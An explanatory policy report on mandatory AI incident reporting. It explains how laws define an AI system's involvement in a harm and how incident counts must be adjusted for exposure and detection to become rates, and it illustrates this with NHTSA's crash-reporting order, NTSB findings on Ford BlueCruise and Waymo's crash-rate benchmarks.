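# Mandatory AI incident reporting: when an AI system counts as involved, and how counts become rates

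## Why a count of AI incidents says little by itself

Mandatory AI incident reporting legally requires companies to notify a public authority of harms that involve an AI system. Governments have long imposed similar duties on airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants, but those for AI are recent and patchy. They can fall on the provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market) or on the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

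Anyone drafting a mandatory reporting law has to decide what counts as involvement, meaning what link between the AI system and a harm makes the harm reportable. They also have to decide how to measure exposure, which is how much people used the system and so how much opportunity for harm there was. Exposure is measured in units such as miles, hours, patient-years or tasks. It is the denominator in an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

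If a regulator doesn't define when an AI system counts as involved in an incident, two companies facing the same event will file differently, and their counts will reflect how their lawyers read the law. Counts also need to be converted into rates, because the most popular product usually has the most reports.

### What the reports are for

How much this matters depends on how the regulator will use the reports. Some reports are meant to bring help quickly. China's cybersecurity rules, for example, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). One report is enough for this purpose, and nobody needs to know how many hours the system ran without trouble. The trigger, meaning the facts that oblige a company to file once it knows them, should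 be early and easy to recognise.

Reports meant for finding defects need detail more than speed, and a wider range of events should trigger them. These include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because they can expose a fault before it hurts anyone. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that reporting lets regulators learn of harms that nobody had listed in advance. They also advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, since over-inclusive criteria in other fields have produced so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They want agencies to review the reports often and revise the criteria, because a narrow list mainly catches harms its drafters already feared and can miss the unexpected ones. A pattern in such reports is a signal that justifies an investigation but does not prove a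 cause. A denominator helps in judging whether a cluster of reports is surprising, but an engineer with three good reports may find the defect without one.

To judge which of two AI systems is safer, a regulator needs the same reporting trigger for both and data on how much each is used. To measure a trend, it needs a consistent trigger and usage data over time, plus some assurance that companies and users have not become better or worse at noticing incidents. A change in the wording of the law can make counts from before and after it impossible to compare.

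A company that expects a fine for an honest voluntary report has a reason not to send it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and found that few reporting systems serve both safety learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Regulators who want both may need separate systems.

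### The arithmetic behind a count

Four quantities determine how many reports arrive:

**reports = exposure × true incident rate × share detected × share reported**

The true incident rate is the number of real incidents per unit of exposure. The share detected, or ascertainment, is the fraction of real incidents that somebody notices and links to the system. The share reported is the fraction of detected incidents that reach the authority. The identity assumes one report per real incident, so duplicates and false alarms would need a further correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same confusion with three factors, combining detection and reporting into one.

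An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites. In a hypothetical example, the operators of two agents report every incident they detect.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 30 |
| Tasks | 60 million | 5 million |
| Reports per million tasks | 2 | 6 |
| Share of incidents detected | 30% | 90% |
| Real incidents | 400 | about 33 |
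| Real incidents per million tasks | about 6.7 | about 6.7 |

A has four times as many reported incidents as B, but B has three times as many per task. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in rates. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval for the reported rate runs from about 4.0 to 8.6 per million tasks for B and from about 1.7 to 2.4 for A. But A's operator detects only 30% of incidents, while B's detects 90%. Dividing each count by the share detected gives the real number of incidents, and the real rates per task are equal. A regulator who acted on the reported rates would have punished B's operator for detecting a larger share of its incidents.

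Detection varies in practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure excludes incidents nobody noticed, but it suggests how much an operator relying only on its monitors could miss or learn of late. The share of incidents reported is sometimes measurable. Wei and Heim mention an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems.

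A count also depends on what is treated as one incident. If a single faulty update leads an agent to delete files for 1,000 customers, the regulator might record one incident or 1,000. Either convention can work, as long as every company uses the same one. Without knowing the convention, a reader can't tell whether System A's 120 reports came from 120 separate faults or from one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count recurring failures, and harm spread over many people or deployments, among the field's unsolved problems.

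A rate based on few incidents is unreliable even when the denominator is good. Abraham and colleagues divided press-reported incidents with autonomous vehicles by the autonomous miles that companies declared to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The raw count was flat and the rate per million miles sloped downward. They took this as a sign that the incidents were due to growing deployment rather than growing danger. The slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

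### Presence, contribution and fault

The arithmetic depends on agreement about which harms involve the system. Laws define involvement in two main ways. A presence rule covers a harm if the system was active near the time it happened, whatever the cause. US crash reporting for automated driving uses a presence rule with a window of 30 seconds before the crash. A contribution rule covers a harm if the system's output or action was a known or suspected cause. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is a contribution rule, since it requires that the system led to the harm "directly or indirectly".

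Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to reorder medicines, and one day a ward runs out of insulin and a patient is harmed. Under a presence rule with a one-day window, the hospital reports the event because the agent was placing orders that day. Under a contribution rule, it reports once somebody suspects that a wrong or missing order helped cause the shortage. Legal fault is a separate question, which depends on whether the provider, the hospital or the wholesaler breached a duty. Perhaps none of them did, and the agent placed a sensible order given the information it had. Or the hospital may have been negligent in leaving the agent unsupervised, even though the shortage was caused by a lorry breaking down. If the law required a finding of fault before an event had to be reported, reports would arrive after the court case, too late for most of the purposes above.

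The same system can have two quite different incident rates in the same year, both correct, depending on which rule decides whether it was involved. Under a presence rule, a company can check its logs to see whether the system was present, which leaves little room for argument, but the resulting count includes harms that would have happened anyway. To interpret that count, the regulator needs the background rate, which is how often the same harm befalls comparable people or operations without the system. A contribution rule is meant to screen out such coincidences, but it leaves the initial judgment to a company with an interest in doubting the link.

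The two best-known public collections of AI incidents use looser language than a statute would. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced archive, accepts "alleged" harms and near harms in which "an AI system is implicated" (wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues), so nobody needs to have established a cause. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many policymakers borrow, has a stricter written definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

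### Counts built from news stories

Whatever the definition, both collections depend heavily on what journalists publish, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. The OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events, roughly 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and everything else. Around ten a day are classed as incidents or hazards. The monitor is likely to count coverage that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens.

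The press controls the last two factors in the identity, and nobody supplies the first. A harm enters the data only if a journalist hears of it, thinks it worth a story and mentions the AI. Deaths and incidents involving famous companies are therefore more likely to be counted than an AI agent quietly corrupting a small firm's accounts.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) gives about 2,700 OECD records for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025, a total that the first eight months of 2026 had already passed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD count rose by about 70% and the database count by about 55%, but the OECD's 2025 figure is more than twelve times as large, partly because it includes hazards.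 The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records since, which could affect the comparison between years. The World Internet Conference warns that growth in records is not the same as growth in actual incidence. Counts would rise with more use of AI, more reporting about AI or more harm per use.

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, which gives researchers a rare chance to check press counts against compulsory ones. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with vehicle incidents in the press-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22. The monthly counts were weakly correlated (r = 0.123), and shifting the series by up to six months to allow for delayed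 news coverage did not produce a significant correlation. When the researchers sorted the months of each series into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two series matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. Some of this mismatch probably comes from scope, since the database includes Teslas under human supervision and a few cases outside California. Even so, the press counts were almost useless for tracking collisions in California.

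Most AI harms have no compulsory data series to check counts against, so researchers improvise. To study deepfake fraud, Abraham and colleagues had no figure for how many deepfakes people make, so they used the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. They accept that the result measures reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use. News-based collections are still useful for spotting new kinds of harm, because one good story is enough to identify them.

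### Where reporting is mandatory today

As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws covering the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil but not the United States or China, using data up to 30 July 2026. Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own, though two of those, France and Germany, rely on EU law. In this sample, no provider outside the EU currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

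Existing reporting duties are often incomplete. Of the 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, 19 set no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. None creates a binding duty to report near misses. Most name a body to receive reports but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the number of reports cannot measure how many serious incidents occur. No instrument requires anyone to combine reports across providers, so a fault shared by several companies' models could go unnoticed.

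Some governments handle AI incidents through older reporting channels, which keep their original triggers, such as a data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. An AI failure that involves none of these may not have to be reported, however bad the outcome. South Korea has a general AI statute, but its only reporting provision in the survey is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The World Internet Conference, using a different sample of 24 countries, found reasonably stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in only about a quarter of them.

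China has several overlapping rules, each with its own trigger. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to report illegal content, even if it harmed no one. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) explains that the cybersecurity measures in force since November 2025 cover harm to networks, systems or data from almost any source, including software defects and natural disasters. Operators outside critical infrastructure have four hours to make a first report. The threshold is high. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* gives as examples a leak of a million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An AI agent that wiped a large company's records could qualify, but a chatbot that gave dangerous advice while its network ran normally probably would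 not. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that a standards committee has also issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and grade their severity.

Since 15 July 2026 China has also regulated AI companions, services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the providers' duties, which include contacting a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger and keeping records when the service itself poses a major safety risk. Providers must also file safety assessments at launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments must state how many users the service has and how long they spend on it, exposure data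 that most reporting laws don't require. The listed duties don't include reporting each harm to a user, so the authorities receive the denominator for a rate of harm but not the number of harms.

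## US crash reports for automated driving: involvement by a 30-second rule

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report certain crashes of vehicles that were partly or wholly driving themselves. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) is close to a pure presence rule, since companies must report a serious crash whether or not the driving system helped cause it.

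The Order covers two kinds of system, which the car industry ranks by level of automation. A Level 2 system, called driver assistance below, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving below, do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Robotaxis belong to this group.

NHTSA wanted the crash reports to find defects. It already received "early warning" reports from manufacturers, but NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why those were not enough. They arrived quarterly, covered a death or injury only if somebody had alleged a defect, and didn't identify which vehicles had driving automation. Robotaxi operators that weren't also manufacturers didn't have to file them.

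### What makes a crash reportable

The current text is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It binds only the companies it names, currently 106, and a company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A crash is reportable if it meets four conditions:

1. It happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and involved a vehicle that the company made, equipped or, for automated driving, operated.
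2. The system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.
3. The crash had one of the outcomes on a list.
4. The company has received notice of it.

For driver assistance, the listed outcomes are a death, a person being taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, and a vehicle hitting a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving, the list also includes a vehicle being towed away. The company must report a crash with any of these outcomes within five days, regardless of which vehicle's airbag deployed or which vehicle the injured person was in.

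Suppose a driver switches off driver assistance on a motorway exit and stops at a red light, where a van runs into the back of the car and the van's airbag opens. The carmaker has to report the crash if the system was switched off 25 seconds before impact, but not if it was switched off 35 seconds before, even though the system is not at fault in either case.

Some property-damage crashes involving automated vehicles must also be reported, but not until the middle of the following month. A crash always counts if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that, it counts only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. A report is therefore required when a robotaxi reverses into a post and does $200 of damage, but not when another car does $800 of damage to a stationary robotaxi.

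This departs slightly from a pure presence rule. NHTSA doesn't ask who was at fault, but for minor crashes only, it uses which vehicle struck the other as a rough substitute for cause. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) says the aim was to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. The agency accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, for instance by stopping in a bad place, and relies on the five-day list to catch the severe cases.

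Since 2023, "engaged" has also covered attempts to switch the system on during the window that the car rejected or that the driver or car aborted. A driver might press the button, fail to notice that the system did not turn on, and take both hands off the wheel. The crash that follows is reportable even though the system never controlled the car. This makes sense for a rule meant to find defects, because a design that leaves drivers unsure whether the system is on can be dangerous even when the system is off.

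### Four versions in four years

The 30-second window has been in the Order since the start. The list of outcomes and the deadlines have changed.

| Version | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2021 | Death, hospital transport, airbag, tow-away or involvement of a vulnerable road user: one day | Same list in one day; all other crashes monthly |
| First amendment, August 2021 | No change | No change |
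| Second amendment, in force May 2023 | Same list, but five days if the only listed outcome is an airbag or tow-away | Same as driver assistance; all other crashes monthly |
| Third amendment, in force June 2025 | Death, hospital transport, airbag or strike of a vulnerable road user: five days | Same list plus tow-away in five days; some property damage monthly |

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved the filing process to a new website. The 2023 version added the definition of "engaged" and the five-day deadline. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe that version as addressing industry concerns. The 2025 version made the largest cuts, removing tow-aways from the driver-assistance list and introducing the property damage test for automated vehicles, which previously had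 to report every crash.

It also narrowed the test for vulnerable road users, which now requires a vehicle to strike one. Under the older versions, a crash met the test if a cyclist allegedly caused it by swerving in front of a car, even if nothing touched the cyclist.

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it required companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after the most noteworthy crashes. A similar law would gain very little from a deadline much shorter than the regulator's reaction time.

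The 2025 amendment also ended the requirement to file a report every month, and this change may matter more. Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), a company with nothing to report still had to state each month that it knew of no new crashes. A company that files nothing today might have had no reportable crashes, or might have missed or ignored them.

All this makes the totals before and after June 2025 hard to compare. A drop in driver-assistance reports could be due to the missing tow-aways alone. But deaths, hospital transports and airbag deployments have been reportable for both kinds of system in every version, so an analyst could build a more consistent series from just those, after removing duplicate reports.

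### "Crash" and "notice"

The definition of a crash starts with a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that "results or allegedly results" in damage, injury or death. If the company's own vehicle made contact, it counts as involved whether or not it caused the crash. The vehicle also counts if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact, by steering, braking, accelerating or otherwise.

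A robotaxi might brake hard for no visible reason, and the driver behind might swerve into a barrier without touching the robotaxi. Under the second half of the definition, the other driver's allegation is enough to make the robotaxi involved, and the usual conditions on engagement and outcome then apply. Without that half, the operator could treat the event as someone else's crash, even though the braking might reveal a serious fault.

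The presence rule therefore contains a contribution rule, which applies only where there was no contact. Some such rule is hard to avoid, because dozens of vehicles may be near a crash, and requiring a report for every one with its system on would produce many useless reports. Because NHTSA accepts an allegation of contribution, the company can't decide the matter in its own favour, although a crash may still go unreported if nobody notices the robotaxi's role. NHTSA calls the definition "broad and objective" and kept it in 2026, saying that it limits the need for subjective judgment by the companies.

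The time limit for reporting starts when a company receives "notice", which the Order defines as information received "from any internal or external source and in any form", such as vehicle data, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company has notice when it knows of facts or alleged facts that meet the definition of a crash or a listed outcome, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts".

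First reports can be incomplete or wrong. NHTSA accepts this because evidence disappears quickly, and in 2026 it rejected suggestions for independent verification partly because checking would delay the reports. Companies must correct important fields when they receive new information, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, says they needn't seek more details after the first report.

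This otherwise strict definition has a gap, because it lists outcomes, such as an airbag deployment or a death, but not whether the system was engaged. A carmaker may learn from a customer that an airbag deployed without learning whether driver assistance was on. NHTSA's guide acknowledges that such crashes may be missing from the data if the customer didn't mention the system and the car sent no record of it.

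### Thirty seconds or five

In 2026, NHTSA sought a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, asked it to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. The Alliance took the figure from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international standard for driver assistance. The passage the Alliance quotes requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of a safety-critical occurrence if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds.

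NHTSA gave two reasons for keeping the 30-second window. First, control takes time to pass between car and driver, and drivers can be confused about whether they or the car has control. Second, changing the window would make it harder to compare new reports with those from earlier years. The agency said it would keep considering the question and invited more data and research.

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 510 feet in five seconds and about 3,080 feet, more than half a mile, in 30. A five-second window is long enough to include a crash that happens after a driver sees a hazard and grabs the wheel. It would miss a crash in which the driver doesn't realise that the system has switched itself off and drifts out of the lane 12 seconds later, a kind of confusion that a safety agency should want to know about.

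The longer window also counts more crashes that only happen to follow a switch-off, and how many more depends on how often drivers switch the system off. If a driver does so four times per hour of assisted driving, the 30-second window adds up to two minutes of unassisted driving to each hour, or about 3%, and the five-second window adds about 0.6%. The choice of window would then barely affect the count if crashes were equally likely in every minute. In stop-start traffic with 30 switch-offs per assisted hour, the additions would be 25% and about 4%. These figures are illustrative, and real handovers probably cluster at junctions and roadworks, where crashes are more likely anyway.

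The added minutes can also distort crash rates. If the count includes crashes up to 30 seconds after the system switched off, but the denominator includes only miles driven with it on, the rate will be too high. The mismatch is small in the first example and substantial in the second. It should be negligible for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, since the system is on for practically the whole trip.

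The Alliance's proposal is also weak here because it would apply five seconds to both kinds of system, while the UN regulation it relies on covers only driver assistance. NHTSA's argument from trends isn't very strong either, because the agency had changed the list of outcomes a year earlier, but that is hardly a reason to add another break in the data.

On balance, the longer window seems the better choice, because analysts can discard irrelevant reports but can't recover crashes that nobody had to report. If each report stated how many seconds before the crash the system switched off, analysts could apply either window to the same data and see how many crashes the choice affects. Neither NHTSA's reply nor the Alliance's letter gives the number of affected crashes.

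### What Ford did not know

The length of the window matters only if the company finds out about the crash, and two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how badly that can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates accidents, describes them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E, travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone in Philadelphia, hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Investigators found no record that the Fords or their drivers braked or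 steered just before impact.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. In both cases Ford then informed NHTSA, as the Order required. The reporting deadline is counted from when a carmaker learns of a crash, so a carmaker can report a death weeks after it happened and still meet the deadline.

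The cars sent data to Ford, but not the data that mattered under the Order. Ford's telematics, the systems that send information from a car to its maker, didn't report whether an airbag had deployed. One telematics program recorded when BlueCruise was on, but its record of the San Antonio trip stopped five and a half minutes before impact and so missed the 30-second window. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't include whether BlueCruise was active.

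The cars' own recorders also left gaps. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car didn't capture the crash. The one in Philadelphia did, but it was designed to store only the last two seconds before impact. A record that short can show that a system was on when the car crashed. But if the system was off for those two seconds, the record can't show whether it had been on 20 seconds earlier, so a carmaker relying on it couldn't apply the Order's 30-second test. No federal rule requires cars to record whether driver assistance was on.

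The Philadelphia crash also supports a presence rule. The Ford's driver was impaired, speeding and probably distracted by a phone. Under a contribution rule, a carmaker could have concluded that the driver caused the crash and that there was nothing to report. But the report led to a finding about the car's design. The NTSB found that the driver-monitoring camera couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object held in the same line of sight, so it would have let this driver use a phone without a warning.

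### Seventy Tesla reports for every Ford report

Ford filed 35 driver-assistance reports between July 2021 and December 2025. It listed telematics as the source for only two, and in one of those, according to its description, the driver told Ford about the crash. NTSB found in NHTSA's database that Tesla filed 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85% of all manufacturers' reports. Sixteen other carmakers filed 31 or fewer each.

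Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, meaning data sent by its cars, whereas Ford depended largely on people telling it about crashes. The difference between the two companies' figures therefore doesn't show that Tesla's system was vastly more dangerous than Ford's.

Telematics reports seem to explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Without them, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, roughly 12 times Ford's total. The true multiple would be higher, because customers or the press would have told Tesla about some of the crashes it learned of through telematics. The rest of the gap could reflect more miles with the system on, more crashes per mile, or customers who are quicker to mention the system when they complain. The reports alone can't separate these explanations.

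Low adoption is a poor explanation for the small numbers elsewhere. The NTSB cites a study of nine large carmakers, excluding Tesla, in which 54% of 2023 models had the lane-centring and speed control that make up a Level 2 system. The NTSB concluded that crashes with driver assistance are probably underreported nationwide. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to automatically notify their makers of any crash that meets the Order's criteria.

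Under the current Order, a company that installs better crash detection receives notice of more crashes, so it has to file more reports and looks worse in the public totals. This gives carmakers an incentive not to improve detection. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, called the reliance on notice a significant weakness in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, submitted during the 2026 renewal. It proposed that a manufacturer able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance should have to identify crashes as well as report them.

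NHTSA kept the definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only telematics. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that must act on every notice it receives still has no obligation to look for crashes it hasn't heard about. NHTSA does check for omissions by comparing the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, which helps most with crashes serious enough to appear in those sources.

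This problem is smaller for automated driving. These vehicles tend to have more sensors and better data links, and many operate in closely monitored fleets. A robotaxi company usually knows within moments that one of its cars has hit something. Its count therefore captures a larger share of crashes than a carmaker's driver-assistance count, which skews comparisons between the two.

### How many reports, and how many crashes

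For the renewal, NHTSA had to estimate how many reports it would receive each year:

| | Companies reporting | Initial reports per year |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, five-day | 43 | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, five-day | 67 | 2,810 |
| Automated driving, monthly | 67 | 2,615 |

Automated driving has 5,425 reports, well above the total for driver assistance, even though driver assistance is in millions of private cars and automated driving is still mostly in test and taxi fleets. About half of the automated-driving reports come from the monthly track, which has no equivalent for driver assistance. Better detection probably accounts for some of the rest. The totals are very weak evidence of which technology is safer.

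The average number of reports per company is also misleading. NHTSA divides 3,704 reports by 43 companies to get 86 each, but if Tesla's share of reports stayed at 85%, the other 42 companies would average about 13.

The Alliance believes NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 reports is too low, because driver assistance is spreading quickly through new cars. It also argues that carmakers' work goes beyond the crashes they report, since they have to examine every crash they hear about to see whether the Order applies. To indicate the scale, it cites an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under the older early warning rules between 2018 and 2022. NHTSA stands by its estimate, which it says is consistent with the reports it has received since the 2025 changes. It allows two hours of work per report.

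A single crash can also lead to several reports. One company might manufacture a robotaxi, another develop its software and a third operate it. Until 2025, each had to report a crash even if the others already had. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that two reports described the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company remains responsible for making sure that one of them files the report.

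Some duplicates remain. NHTSA assigns a common identifier to reports of the same incident, but warns that missing or incorrect details, such as a wrong vehicle number, can prevent reports from being matched. The count for a single company can also be uncertain. NHTSA's online charts showed 31 reports for Ford when its archived files contained 35. The NTSB suspects that NHTSA had decided some of the 35 weren't reportable.

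Researchers need the written narrative to judge whether the system contributed to each crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports objects that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. This objection is especially strong under a presence rule, because crashes are reported whether or not the system contributed to them.

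### Why NHTSA does not ask for mileage

The Order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns data users that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure.

In its 2026 reply to comments, NHTSA declined to add total fleet mileage to the reporting requirements. It described the Order as an early warning system built on individual crash reports, not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It said that collecting mileage would change the program's focus and add to the burden on companies, and that it could request the figure if a particular investigation needed it. It also declined to require reports of near misses, citing a similar burden.

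This position is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, which a few detailed reports can reveal without a denominator. It is less convincing for spotting trends. If a company's reports double in six months, NHTSA would want to know whether the company's fleet doubled too. If the agency asks only after opening an investigation, it must first decide without that figure whether the rise is worth investigating.

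Mileage would also be harder to report for driver assistance than for automated driving. Robotaxi operators can total their miles from fleet logs, and companies testing autonomous vehicles already report theirs to California. For driver assistance, the useful figure is miles driven with the system on, which carmakers with limited telematics may not have. Total mileage would be easier to estimate but would include miles driven with the system off.

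The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objects to the Order partly because the data lack "context or normalization based on the number of vehicles or miles traveled". It says they don't meet the standard needed for valid statistical comparison. This criticism is correct, but none of the changes the Alliance recommends would add the missing mileage. It recommends dropping driver assistance from the Order, excluding minor property damage, shortening the window and extending the deadline to five business days. It does support a national data repository for automated driving in principle, provided that states can't impose their own reporting requirements.

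NHTSA plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions. The current version runs for three years from April 2025, and the agency has said that a published proposal may let the public comment on its nature and scope. Until NHTSA collects mileage, anyone publishing a crash rate for robotaxis has to combine crash counts from the Order with mileage from another source.

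## Robotaxi crash rates: what it takes to turn reports into crashes per mile

Companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance between mid-June and the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). NHTSA says its follow-up on reports under the current Order contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. Without mileage, the crash counts can't show whether vehicles using either technology crash more often than human drivers.

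Researchers can calculate crashes per mile for one company. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, voluntarily publishes the mileage of its driverless robotaxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't work out how often their vehicles crash.

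### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its crashes using the reports it files under the federal Order. It compares its crash rate with a human benchmark, an estimate of the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
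|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The rates are Waymo's, and the crash counts are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The rate ratio is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 0.18 means an 82% lower crash rate. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which are standard for counts of rare events. They treat the human benchmark as known, which has little effect because the human data cover billions of miles and nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller numbers. The interval for serious injuries is wide relative to its ratio because it is based on three crashes, but its upper end is still 85% below the human rate.

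Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that this study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The current data show the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes compared with 404 expected. An earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the estimate has changed little since then, although the mileage has grown 38-fold.

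A stable average crash rate can still hide a bad software release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million miles through December 2025, which means Waymo drove roughly a third of its total in the following six months. The average combines those miles with years of driving by older software versions. Waymo acknowledges this and says that splitting the data further would leave too few crashes to analyse.

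### Making the human figures comparable

The intervals account only for chance. They would be just as narrow if the human benchmark were badly wrong, so the result depends on how well Waymo matched the two sets of data.

Human crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in its Phoenix benchmark. Waymo therefore uses crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways.

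Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so they average three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five, the rate human drivers would have with that split. If the fleet has four crashes per million miles, its rate is 33% higher than the city average but 20% lower than that of people driving in the same places.

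Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does more of its driving late at night than other drivers do, and too high if it does less.

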